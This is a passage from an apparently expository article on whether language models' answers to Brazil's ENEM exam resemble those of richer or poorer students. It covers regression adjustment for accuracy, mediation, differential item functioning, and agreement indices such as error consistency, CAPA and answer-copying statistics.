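When SES is the only predictor, each extra point on the SES score is associated with 0.0321 more overlap with GPT-3.5. Students' scores run from about 2 to 8, and over that range the difference adds up to 0.19, or about 35 more matching answers on a 180-question exam. When the regression also includes accuracy, the same six-point increase is associated with 0.0036 less overlap, or about two-thirds of one question. Poorer students therefore match GPT-3.5 very slightly more than richer students with the same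 accuracy.

The change from 0.0321 to −0.0006 follows a fixed rule. When a regression leaves out a relevant predictor, the coefficient on the remaining one absorbs part of its effect. Here, the SES-only coefficient equals the SES coefficient from the full regression, plus the accuracy coefficient times the rise in accuracy that goes with one point of SES. Locatelli and colleagues don't report that last number, but the others imply that it is about 0.052:

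$$0.0321 \approx -0.0006 + 0.6300\times 0.0519$$

Students whose SES score is one point higher answer about five percentage points more of the exam questions correctly, and this difference in accuracy fully explains why their answers are more similar to GPT-3.5's.

The correlations also fit the explanation that SES is related to overlap only through accuracy. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.94 with overlap and 0.44 with SES. If the explanation is right, the correlation between SES and overlap should be the product of the two, 0.41, which is what Locatelli and colleagues found. Because accuracy and SES are only moderately correlated, it is also easier for the regression to separate their effects. If rich students always had high scores and poor students always had low ones, no statistical method could do so.

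The regressions give a better idea of how students at each end scored. At an SES score of 2, the SES-only line gives an overlap of 0.23, which corresponds to about 20% accuracy on the accuracy-only line. At an SES score of 8, the overlap is 0.42 and the accuracy is 51%. These figures are rough, since they treat both relationships as straight lines and the SES score may not correspond exactly to the eight levels. But the 39.8% average that Taschetto and Fileto found lies between them, as it should, whereas the published figures of 47% and 77% are both above that average.

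The gap between the two ends is still about 30 points, so the basic argument holds. A model that gave all its probability to the correct answer on every question would be at a distance of 0.78 from a group in which 20% answer each question correctly, and 0.55 from a group in which 51% do. The difference between those distances is about the same as it is for groups at 47% and 77%.

### What the regression could have missed

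The R² of 0.889 mostly follows from the arithmetic relationship between overlap and accuracy, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that accuracy matters and background doesn't.

An invented exam shows how high R² would be with no social differences. Suppose a model is certain of every answer and right on 68% of 180 questions. Students average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly the spread in Taschetto and Fileto's data. Each student has the same chance of being right on every question, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the four wrong options. Accuracy then accounts for about 89% of the variation in overlap. The close match with the real figure is a coincidence, because real questions differ in difficulty and real models aren't always certain, but readers should still expect an R² of around 0.9 before looking at the data.

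After accounting for accuracy, little variation is left for SES to explain, and most of it is chance in how individual students answer. Adding SES raises R² by less than 0.001, which is under 1% of what accuracy leaves unexplained. This small increase doesn't rule out a difference between groups, because chance largely averages out over thousands of students while a consistent difference would remain. The SES coefficient is a better guide, and it is close to zero for all three models. Locatelli and colleagues estimated it precisely, with p-values below 0.001, but in a very large sample a coefficient can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

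Accuracy and overlap are also calculated from the same answers, so luck affects both. A student who guesses a question correctly gains accuracy, and also gains overlap if the model favours the correct option. Some of the correlation of 0.94 comes from this shared luck, which is not evidence of whether people and models know similar things. A researcher could avoid this by measuring accuracy on half the questions and overlap on the other half. But half an exam measures ability less well, so SES might then appear to matter only because it helps predict the ability that the shorter test misses.

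A more serious weakness is that the regression uses one overall score. Two students with the same total can get very different questions right, and a model that is good at humanities and bad at mathematics will match the one with similar strengths much more than the other.

Two invented students, Ana and Bruno, each get 90 of 180 questions right, including 20 in natural sciences. Ana gets 30 in languages, 30 in humanities and 10 in mathematics, while Bruno gets 25, 25 and 20. If a model gives the correct option a probability equal to GPT-4's accuracy in each subject and spreads the rest evenly over the other options, its overlap is 0.44 with Ana and 0.39 with Bruno. This difference of about 0.05 comes entirely from the mix of subjects. It is roughly nine times the 0.0048 change in overlap that the regression attributes to GPT-4 over the whole range of socioeconomic status (SES).

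The subject mix could matter in the real data because the gap between rich and poor students varies by subject. By the count of most common answers, the richest level is ahead of the poorest by 11 questions in languages and 10 in humanities, but by 16 in natural sciences and 18 in mathematics. The models were close to guessing in mathematics. If rich students also get more of their points there than poor students with the same total score, their answers will overlap less with the models' answers. This would produce a small negative SES coefficient like the ones Locatelli and colleagues found. The negative sign may therefore have nothing to do with bias in either direction, although they took it as a suggestion that the models aren't biased towards privileged groups.

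The same effect could hide a small tendency for the models to share the richest students' mistakes, so an SES coefficient near zero doesn't rule this out. A student who is right 40% of the time gives 108 wrong answers. Suppose the models gave, on average, one percentage point more probability to the wrong options that the richest students choose than to those that the poorest students choose. That would raise the richest students' overlap by 0.006. If the richest students also had two or three more of their correct answers in mathematics and correspondingly fewer in languages and humanities, the two effects would roughly cancel, leaving a slightly negative coefficient. To check for such a tendency, researchers would have to look at the wrong answers separately, which Locatelli and colleagues didn't do.

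The straight regression line is inaccurate for very good students. A perfect student's overlap with a model equals the average probability the model gives to the correct option. The line predicts an overlap of about 0.83 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's top choice was right on 68% of the questions and received an average probability of 0.90, which leaves an average of 0.10 for all the other options. Even if GPT-4 had given the correct option a probability of 1 whenever its top choice was right, and all the leftover probability whenever it was wrong, the overlap couldn't exceed about 0.79.

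The relationship must therefore flatten towards the top. The extra questions that an average student gets right, compared with a weak one, are probably mostly easy ones that GPT-4 also gets right, so overlap rises quickly. The questions that separate an excellent student from a perfect one are more likely to be hard mathematics questions, which GPT-4 usually got wrong, so they add little overlap. The slope of the regression line supports this explanation. If GPT-4 gave the correct option a probability of 0.68 on every question, each extra point of accuracy would add 0.60 points of overlap. The regression gives 0.75, so the better students seem to have gained mainly on questions that GPT-4 could answer.

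This may have had little effect on the overall fit, since few students score above 80%. But high scorers are disproportionately rich, so any error in the line at those scores can shift the SES coefficient. That coefficient is only −0.0006, so even a small error could change its sign.

### How far the conclusion holds

Locatelli and colleagues concluded that there was "little evidence of bias" in the multiple-choice answers, because similarity was much more strongly related to accuracy than to SES. They were right about the pattern they set out to explain. Holding accuracy fixed shrank the difference between students at opposite ends of the SES scale from about 35 matching answers to less than one, for a Brazilian model as well as for American ones. The weaknesses above could be hiding a gap that large only if a large opposing effect happened to cancel it in all three models. Whether the analysis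 should adjust for higher scores that come from better schooling is a separate question.

Elsewhere they write, more strongly, that the models show "no biases of this kind" and that model outputs "represent no group of humans". A regression on total scores would miss some small biases, so it can't rule them out. The second claim is about a different comparison. It rests partly on distances between the models and whole groups of students, which depend heavily on how confident a model is, and partly on the exam's essay, where a simple classifier could tell human and model texts apart with 98% accuracy.

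The result also covers only one way of dividing students. Inep's records include race, gender, age, city and type of school, but Locatelli and colleagues chose socioeconomic status because earlier Brazilian research had found that income affects exam results most. Socioeconomic status is therefore a good choice for showing the accuracy effect, which is largest where groups' scores differ most, but it is less suited to finding shared mistakes. Groups with similar average scores, such as students from two regions with equally good schools, would be easier to compare, because their total scores couldn't explain any difference in their overlap with a model.

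### Newer models and other exams

No one appears to have repeated the analysis with newer models or on another country's exam. Locatelli and colleagues suggested trying other countries and thought their methods would need few changes. They also warned that their results would be hard to reproduce once the models became obsolete, as they now are. Several later studies used similar material to answer different questions.

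Taschetto and Fileto came closest to testing whether a model and a social group choose the same wrong options. They had ten models' answers to the 2022 and 2023 exams and individual candidates' records, including the family questionnaire. But they wanted to place the models on the same ability scale as people, so they reduced each answer to right or wrong and didn't divide students by background. This removed the information needed for the comparison. Since they logged the models' complete responses first, someone could use those logs to make it.

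Comparing the models' wrong answers with students' mistakes would be most informative for the weaker models in the study, because they made more errors. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was right on 53% of the questions and GPT-4o Mini on 63%, while the strongest model, o3, was right on 94%.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 2017 to 2022. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but underestimated how hard they were for students. Telling the models about the students' backgrounds changed the ratings only slightly and inconsistently. However, rating how hard a question is for other people is different from answering it, so a model could judge difficulty badly and still make the same mistakes as one social group.

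*Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 could simulate fourth-grade pupils taking a different exam, the international mathematics test TIMSS 2011. The simulated pupils scored too high and differed too little from one another, and GPT-5 was worse in this respect than GPT-4o. Adding details of the pupils' backgrounds increased the variation only modestly. The models were asked to answer as children would, so the results don't show which children they resemble when they aren't simulating anyone.

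## If a group's higher scores explain the similarity, is that still bias?

In the Brazilian data, family background made almost no difference to how closely students' answers matched a model's once accuracy was held fixed. But richer families can get their children better schooling, which makes the children's answers more accurate and therefore more like those of an accurate model. This makes accuracy a mediator, a step on the path from background to similarity, rather than a confounder that distorts the comparison. Adjusting for accuracy therefore removes the part of background's effect that works through it, and people disagree about whether to count that part as bias.

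### Confounders and mediators

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, as region could in Brazil. Families are richer on average in the south than in the north, and if schools in the two regions also teach different things, region will affect how students answer. Rich students could then resemble a model because more of them live in the south, even if wealth made no difference to anyone's answers. Adjusting for region would remove this false effect of wealth.

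Adjusting for a mediator removes a real effect. Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, gives the example of smoking, which causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs. If a researcher compared only smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar, smoking would look much less dangerous than it is. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this mistake overcontrol bias.

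A regression can't tell a confounder from a mediator. As *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out, both are associated with the cause and with the outcome, so researchers have to decide from what they know about the world. Here that is fairly easy. An exam score can't change how much education a student's parents had, so accuracy doesn't cause family background. The main paths are

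$$\text{background}\to\text{schooling}\to\text{accuracy}\to\text{similarity}$$

$$\text{background}\to\text{topics known, wrong options chosen}\to\text{similarity}$$

The total effect of background is how much similarity would change if a student's background changed, along with everything background affects, including accuracy. The direct effect is how much similarity would change if background changed but accuracy stayed the same. If no other factor, such as region, distorts the estimates, the regression on socioeconomic status alone gives the total effect, and the regression that includes accuracy gives the direct effect, which was close to zero.

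The raw difference is enough to show that a model's answers look more like those of rich students. To show that wealth produces this difference, we need the total effect of wealth, including any part that comes through higher scores. The claim that a model has absorbed habits or mistakes particular to well-off people, perhaps from its training text, requires a direct effect, meaning one that doesn't come through scores, because a model can learn correct answers without learning anything else about the people who give them.

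The direct effect may have more than one value. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes a controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator (here, the score) at one level for everyone, from a natural direct effect, which leaves it at the level each person would otherwise have had. The choice matters on an exam because good students make few mistakes. If a model gave one percentage point more probability to rich students' wrong options than to poor students', the rich students' overlap would rise by 0.006 among students who are right 40% of the time, by 0.001 among those who are right 90% of the time, and not at all among those who are always right.

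### Gaps in scores and differences between equally able people

Test designers have argued about a similar problem for decades. They call a gap in scores "impact" when it comes from a real difference in what two groups know. A question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when equally able people from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea to a definition Scheuneman published in 1979.

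Two groups can have different average total scores without differential item functioning (DIF). The tutorial *Checking Equity* uses results from a 20-question American test of how the body keeps its internal conditions stable. Men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, but three statistical methods found no question that was harder for women than for men with the same overall performance. The tutorial concludes that the gap reflects a real difference in understanding. With only 246 men and 405 women, though, the methods could have missed small differences on individual questions.

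DIF can also exist without a gap in total scores. The same tutorial simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have identical distributions, averaging 11.60 out of 20. Two of the questions still show DIF, and all three methods detect it.

Two groups with the same average score may do well on different questions, which can make a model resemble one group more than the other. If a model correctly answers a question that men get right more often than women, and misses one that women get right more often than men, it will look closer to men, even if it has no other connection with them.

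DIF doesn't necessarily make a question unfair. On an entrance exam for Czech medical schools, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. The faculty thought this was because women spend more time with children, and kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied about 42,000 questions written for American school tests and similarly found that many of the words that predicted DIF belonged to minor topics the test designers had deliberately included.

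In other cases the question measures something it shouldn't, so a wrong answer can be poor evidence of what someone knows. *Checking Equity* describes a study of a science test for fifth graders in Massachusetts, in which researchers interviewed children about questions that experts had flagged. On five of the six questions, children from low-income homes and children still learning English were more likely to answer incorrectly, even when they had shown in the interview that they understood the science.

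### Is it right to adjust for accuracy?

The case for adjusting resembles the usual defence of standardised tests. In 2019, opponents of admissions tests asked the University of California to stop using them, arguing that lower average scores among poorer students proved the tests were biased. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) replied that this was like blaming a thermometer for global warming. It attributed the gaps to unequal educational opportunities and said they should prompt a closer search for bias but aren't evidence of it by themselves.

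Courts reason in a similar way about hiring. Pearl quotes an American ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes qualifications, so the question is about the direct effect of race. By analogy, a model would be biased towards rich students only if it matched them more closely than it matched equally accurate poor students.

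Another problem with counting the total effect as bias is that a developer could reduce the bias by making the model worse. A model that guesses at random resembles every student equally when similarity is measured by overlap, so it would count as the least biased. It would be strange to call that an improvement for poor students, who presumably want correct answers as much as anyone else.

One argument against adjusting for scores is that an indirect effect is still an effect. Weissman points out that researchers can turn any direct effect into an indirect one by measuring enough of the steps in between, so an indirect effect is no less real. If unequal schooling gives rich students higher scores, comparing only students with equal scores removes the consequences of that inequality from the result. Reporting that social background doesn't matter would then be misleading.

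Researchers who study health disparities have had to decide explicitly which variables it is legitimate to adjust for. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) calls these variables "allowable". When measuring unequal medical care, for example, it allows adjustment for how ill patients are, since sicker people need more care, but not for their socioeconomic status, which is irrelevant to what care they need. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) treats a hiring gap that comes from education as legitimate, and one that comes from applicants' hobbies as unfair, because hobbies often reveal gender. Someone who thinks that access to education is itself unfair might disagree that the education gap is legitimate. Regression can't show who is right, so *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) leaves it to experts in the particular field to say which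 causal paths count as discrimination.

Opponents of adjusting for accuracy can also question the answer key. An exam might ask students to calculate a tip for a waiter, and a student who understands percentages but knows "tip" only as the end of an object could get the question wrong. If many questions are like this, accuracy measures familiarity with what the examiners take for granted as well as knowledge. A model that reproduces the key will then resemble the students who share that familiarity, and adjusting for accuracy will hide the resemblance.

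Searching for DIF may not reveal the problem, because test designers usually judge ability by the score on the same test. If every question were slightly too hard for poor students who know the material, their total scores would fall, so they would look less able and no single question would stand out. The thermometer analogy assumes that people have checked the instrument against something else, but test designers often check exams against other exams or university grades, which can have the same fault. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who objected in 1971 that earlier work on test fairness had assumed a perfect yardstick.

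The argument for adjusting for accuracy seems stronger if the question is only whether the model itself is biased. A model that gets the answers right hasn't copied anything particular to rich students, and it would resemble poor students just as much if their schools were equally good. But the total effect matters for some uses. If an exam board tried out new questions on a model instead of on students, the results would look more like a wealthy school's than a poor one's, and the board would underestimate how hard the questions were for most candidates, even if accuracy explained the resemblance.

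### Do ENEM questions work equally for everyone?

If ENEM questions are harder for poor students than for equally able rich ones, adjusting for accuracy is less neutral. In *Analyzing the Equity of the Brazilian National High School Exam*, Guardieiro, Raimundo and Poco looked for such questions in the 2019 exam. They had the answers of about 1.1 million students finishing high school that year, and compared students from different groups whose official scores fell in the same narrow range. They counted a family as low-income if its income per person was less than half the minimum wage, and as high-income if it was more than twice the minimum wage.

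| Subject | By income | By race | By gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Harder for low-income than high-income students | Harder for black and brown than white students | Harder for women |
| English | Harder for low-income than high-income students | Harder for black than white students | Harder for women |
| Spanish | Harder for low-income than high-income students | Harder for black than white students | No consistent difference reported |
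| Natural sciences | Harder for low-income than middle- or high-income students | Harder for black than white or brown students | No consistent difference reported |
| Humanities and mathematics | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The abstract describes natural sciences as "considerably more egalitarian" than languages, although the detailed results show consistent disadvantages for black and low-income students in natural sciences. Both may be true, because the statistical test ranks the groups on each question to detect whether one is consistently ahead, and a group could be ahead on most questions by a tiny amount. Guardieiro and colleagues also looked at the size of the differences. They found that high-income students had a clear advantage in the foreign languages, especially English, but no income group dominated the Portuguese questions.

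An advantage in English isn't necessarily a flaw in the questions, because they are supposed to test English and richer students may have had more lessons. But most of the languages exam is in Portuguese, so two students with the same languages score can differ a lot in their English. Guardieiro and colleagues count about 84% of high-income students choosing the English questions over the Spanish ones, compared with 44% of low-income students.

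ENEM's official scores depend on which questions a student got right as well as how many, so the number of correct answers accounted for only 76% of the variation in scores on the 2013 natural sciences exam, according to Barroso, Massunaga and Rubini (2017), in *Brazilian National High School Examination*. One group can therefore do better throughout a test than another group with the same official score. Locatelli and colleagues adjusted for the share of correct answers. If two groups have the same share, the one that does better on some questions must do worse on others.

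Differences in subject strengths could affect the models' overlap with each group, even when total scores are equal. Suppose rich students get one more English question right than poor students with the same total, and one fewer mathematics question. If GPT-4's probabilities match its accuracy in each subject and it spreads the remaining probability evenly across the wrong answers, this difference raises its overlap with rich students by about 0.004. That is nearly as large as the difference the regression found for GPT-4 in the opposite direction. The 2019 results can't show whether rich and poor students differed in this way in 2022, when the questions were different.

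### How an unmeasured factor can mislead

Comparing students with equal accuracy can make groups seem to differ when they don't. Epidemiologists call a similar problem the birth-weight paradox. Babies of smokers are more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Cinelli and colleagues explain that smoking, malnutrition and birth defects can each cause low birth weight. If the mother didn't smoke, an underweight baby is more likely to be underweight because of malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be more dangerous than smoking. This is why smoking looks protective among underweight babies.

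School quality could play the role of the birth defects. Imagine that poor students at ordinary schools get 40% of questions right, that a rich family adds ten points, and that an excellent school adds another ten. A lottery assigns places at the excellent school regardless of wealth. Among students who score 50%, every poor student attended the excellent school and no rich student did. Suppose that school's textbooks lead its students to make some of the same mistakes as the model, raising their overlap with it by 0.02 beyond what accuracy implies. Then, among students with this score, the poor will appear to resemble the model more than the rich by 0.02, even though wealth has no direct effect on which mistakes students make.

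The same factor can hide a real difference. If wealth directly raised overlap by 0.02 in this example, the two effects would cancel and the regression would estimate a direct effect of zero. If the school instead taught students to avoid the model's mistakes, rich students would falsely appear closer to it. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) describes the general case, in which an unmeasured cause of both the mediator and the outcome makes a direct effect appear where none exists. The total effect doesn't have this problem here, because the lottery is unrelated to wealth until the researcher holds accuracy fixed.

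Brazil's federal schools could have this effect. They are public, pay their teachers much more than state schools do, and taught only about 2% of the graduating students who took ENEM in 2014. Barroso and colleagues report that students at federal schools averaged 559 in natural sciences, compared with 535 at private schools and 470 at state schools. A poor student with a high score is therefore more likely than other poor students to have attended a federal school. Barroso and colleagues also asked whether the gaps between types of school were impact or DIF, but didn't test this.

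The poor students who take the exam are also unrepresentative of poor students in general, even before any adjustment for accuracy. State schools enrol about 85% of Brazilian high school students but supplied only about 75% of the graduating candidates, so many of their students never apply. Those who do are probably more ambitious or better prepared than their classmates.

Researchers can reduce these problems by adding type of school and region to the regression. But schools of the same type vary a lot, and family background partly determines which type a student attends, so the adjustment also removes the effect that background has on answers through school type. Comparing rich and poor students within the same school would do more to rule out differences in teaching, but the 2022 data don't identify the schools. Researchers can at best calculate how strongly school quality would have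 to affect both scores and wrong answers to change the conclusion.

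## How can accuracy be taken out of the comparison?

Adding total scores to a regression, as Locatelli and colleagues did, removes most of the effect of accuracy, but it can't separate a shared mistake from a shared strength in one subject. People in other fields who worked on much the same problem ended up comparing answers question by question. Vision scientists did this to learn whether computers and people misread the same pictures, exam boards to catch students who copied, and test designers to find unfair questions.

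### Error consistency

The simplest correction is to check whether a model and a person fail the same questions more often than expected from their scores. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) called this error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* and used it to compare image-recognition networks with people.

First, count the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, $c_{obs}$. Two unrelated answerers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree in this sense on a share

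$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the questions. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be if perfect agreement were possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 means that they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of an exam, one person on 80% and another on 50%. By chance, the model and the first person would both be right on 76% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 77%. For the second person, the figures are 47.5% and 2.5%, which gives 50% agreement. Subtracting each chance figure from the observed agreement removes the extra agreement that the first person gets just by answering more questions correctly.

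However, a gap in accuracy still limits how often two answerers can agree. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of language models before and after compression, includes a proof that two answerers can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is right. By the same reasoning, they can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. The model and the first person can therefore both be right on at most 80% of the questions and both wrong on at most 5%, so their agreement can't exceed 85%.

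| | Person right 80% of the time | Person right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Highest possible agreement | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Highest possible error consistency | 0.35 | 0.10 |

If both students miss every question the model misses, the model's failures fit both of them as well as they can. Yet its error consistency is 0.35 with the better student and 0.10 with the weaker one, so comparing the two numbers would again suggest that the model resembles the better student.

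One remedy is to divide each value by its ceiling. When the model makes fewer errors than the person, the rescaled value is $(s-e)/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of the whole exam that the person misses and $s$ is the share they miss of the questions the model misses. It equals 1 for both people in the example. But $s$ is calculated from only the few questions the model misses. A model with 95% accuracy misses ten questions on a 200-question exam, and if the weaker student happens to get one more of those ten wrong, the rescaled value rises by 0.20.

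*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains the ceiling with a model of copying. In this model, an answerer copies a person's successes and failures on some fraction of the questions and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the fraction copied. An answerer who scores 95% can copy from someone who scores 80% on at most a quarter of the questions, and reaches that limit only by getting all the others right. If the person scores 50%, the limit is a tenth.

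Klein and colleagues also showed that if the person is right exactly half the time, error consistency equals the copied fraction, regardless of the other answerer's accuracy. They therefore recommend tasks on which people are right about half the time. This makes error consistency easier to interpret, but it still can't exceed 0.10 for a model that scores 95%. A researcher also can't meet this condition for two social groups at once if one of them scores higher on the same questions.

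Comparing students from different groups who have the same score works better. Chance agreement and the ceiling are then the same for both groups, so a difference in error consistency can't come from total accuracy. The drawback is that students with extreme scores are left out, because there may be few rich students with very low scores or poor students with very high ones to match them.

Error consistency is also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of answerers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people, every model's interval overlapped its neighbours' in the ranking. They suggest using at least 1,000 questions, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. The Brazilian exam has 180 questions, with 45 in each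 subject. A model with 95% accuracy would miss about two questions in a subject. If a researcher estimates the uncertainty by redrawing 45 questions at random with replacement, about 13% of the draws will include neither missed question, and the model's error consistency with everyone will be zero in those draws.

Data from thousands of students give a very precise estimate of the share of each group that fails a question, but they don't make up for a short exam. The model's failures still come from the same 180 questions, and a different exam might have produced different failures.

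The measure also does not distinguish between wrong options. If a model answers "refugees" to the question about the two stateless sisters and a student answers "exiled", error consistency counts that as agreement because both are wrong. It can therefore detect difficulty alignment but not wrong-answer alignment.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to fix this and to make use of a model's probabilities. It has the same form as error consistency, but agreement now means giving the same answer. For two models on a test with $k$ options per question,

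$$c^p_{obs}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\sum_a P_1(a|q)\,P_2(a|q)$$

$$c^p_{exp}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^p_{obs}-c^p_{exp}}{1-c^p_{exp}}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option.

When an answerer doesn't give probabilities, Goel and colleagues assign the chosen option a probability of 1. If one of the two "models" is a student, $c^p_{obs}$ is the student's overlap with the other. The expected agreement, $c^p_{exp}$, is the accuracy effect. The numerator, $c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}$, is therefore the overlap minus the accuracy effect, which leaves the difficulty alignment and any excess agreement on wrong options.

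CAPA's denominator brings back some of the accuracy gap. For a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, the accuracy effect is 0.56 with people who are right 77% of the time and 0.37 with people who are right 47% of the time. If overlap exceeds the accuracy effect by 0.05 in both cases, CAPA is 0.11 for the higher-scoring group and 0.08 for the lower-scoring group. It is therefore safer to report the numerator alone when comparing groups.

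CAPA also has a ceiling. A model that puts all its probability on one answer to each question and is right on 95% of them can have a CAPA of at most 0.37 with someone who scores 80%, and 0.13 with someone who scores 50%. Goel and colleagues recognised that a large difference in accuracy limits how high CAPA can go. When they tested whether language models give better grades to models similar to themselves, they included accuracy in the regression alongside CAPA.

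The more serious problem is the assumption that errors spread evenly over the wrong options, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models of many sizes on four-option questions and found that even the small models, when wrong, chose the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, that figure would be a third.

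Models' errors cluster in the same way on *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test about proverbs. Even in Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, more than half of those that got a typical question wrong chose the same option. Some of that clustering is chance, because when only a few models miss a question, one wrong option will usually get more answers than the others.

Uneven wrong options can make CAPA point to the lower-scoring group. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong option that attracts 70% of all errors, while the other three attract 10% each, and that this is equally true of the model and of both groups. Two independent errors then coincide 52% of the time, not the 25% that CAPA assumes. The model has no special relationship with either group, and no question is harder than another:

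| | Group right 77% of the time | Group right 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that CAPA expects by chance | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Actual agreement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| CAPA | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The model seems to share more with the lower-scoring group only because that group makes more errors, and everyone who errs tends to pick the same wrong option. A better baseline would use how often people choose each wrong option. No comparable correction exists for the Jensen-Shannon distance, and Goel and colleagues describe adjusting it for accuracy as an open problem.

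### Indices for detecting copied exams

Exam boards have long needed a realistic estimate of how many mistakes two students would share without copying. Two students who give the same wrong answers may have copied, or they may have fallen for the same tempting options. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, point out that students with very similar educational backgrounds are also likely to give similar answers without copying. An investigator of cheating has to rule out this effect of shared background, which is what a study of bias needs to measure.

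The Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, used the K-index to judge shared wrong answers. The investigator names a source, the student who may have supplied the answers, and a suspected copier. Let $W_s$ be the number of questions that the source got wrong, and $M$ the average number of those wrong answers matched by students who made as many errors as the suspect. The chance of matching any one of the source's wrong answers is then about $P=M/W_s$, and the K-index is the probability of at least as many matches as the suspect's $W_{cs}$:

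$$K=\sum_{j=W_{cs}}^{W_s}\binom{W_s}{j}P^j(1-P)^{W_s-j}$$

Suppose the source made 40 errors, and students with as many errors as the suspect match 12 of them on average, so $P$ is 12/40, or 0.30. If the suspect matches 18, the K-index is about 0.03, which means 18 or more matches would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

Holland checked the K-index against real exams in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (1996) and found that it tends to overstate the probability of a chance match, which makes it less likely to flag innocent students. Sotaridona and Meijer ran simulations in *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying* and likewise found that the index raised fewer false alarms than the chosen threshold allowed.

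To study bias, a researcher can treat the language model as the source and its answers as fixed, since the students' answers can't have influenced it. The researcher groups students by number of errors and checks whether rich or poor students in each group match more of the model's wrong answers. If students with 90 errors usually have 12 matches, but the rich ones average 12.3 and the poor ones 11.8, the rich students share slightly more of the model's mistakes. This comparison of averages doesn't need the probability formula, because it isn't used to accuse anyone.

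This baseline comes from real students, so it is higher when a wrong option tempts everyone. But a student can match more of the model's wrong answers either by missing more of the questions the model missed or by choosing the same wrong options on those questions, and the K-index combines the two. If most of the model's errors are in mathematics, students who are weak in mathematics will match more of them than students with the same total score who are weak in history. Running the comparison separately for each subject reduces this problem. Counting only the questions that both the student and the model missed isolates the choice of wrong option.

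The K-index also can't detect copying if the source has no wrong answers. Lewis and Thayer (1998) pointed this out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, and found that the index has low power even when the source has many wrong answers. Comparing groups is easier than judging a single pair, because thousands of students contribute to each average. But if the model missed only nine questions, one or two of them could change the result.

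#### Omega and a model of option choice

Omega, another index of copying, uses all the answers and predicts each one from the student's ability. It relies on the nominal response model, a formula for how likely a student is to choose each option. For a student of ability $\theta$, the probability of choosing option $v$ on question $q$ is

$$\pi_{qv}(\theta)=\frac{e^{\xi_{qv}+\lambda_{qv}\theta}}{\sum_h e^{\xi_{qh}+\lambda_{qh}\theta}}$$

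The intercept $\xi$ describes how attractive the option is to a student of average ability, and the slope $\lambda$ how its attraction changes as ability rises. Software estimates both from many students' answers. Here is how the question about the sisters might work, with invented values and ability measured so that 0 is average:

| Option | Intercept | Slope | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
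|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless (correct) | 0 | 1 | 12% | 30% | 52% |
| Refugees | 0 | 0.5 | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Exiled | −0.5 | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 7% |
| Fugitives | −1 | −0.5 | 19% | 11% | 4% |
| Clandestine | −1 | −0.5 | 19% | 11% | 4% |

Among students who miss the question, 22% choose "refugees" at the lowest ability in the table and 67% do at the highest. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* makes the general point that some wrong options may be "more wrong" than others.

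In this example, if rich students are stronger on average, a model that answers "refugees" will seem to share their mistakes, even if wealth doesn't influence which wrong option anyone chooses. Looking only at wrong answers therefore doesn't remove accuracy from the comparison.

To calculate omega with the language model as the source, let $v_q$ be the model's answer to question $q$. A student's expected number of matches is the sum of the probabilities of choosing the model's answers, $E=\sum_q\pi_{qv_q}(\theta)$. If the student actually matches $O$ of them,

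$$\omega=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{\sum_q\pi_{qv_q}(\theta)\,(1-\pi_{qv_q}(\theta))}}$$

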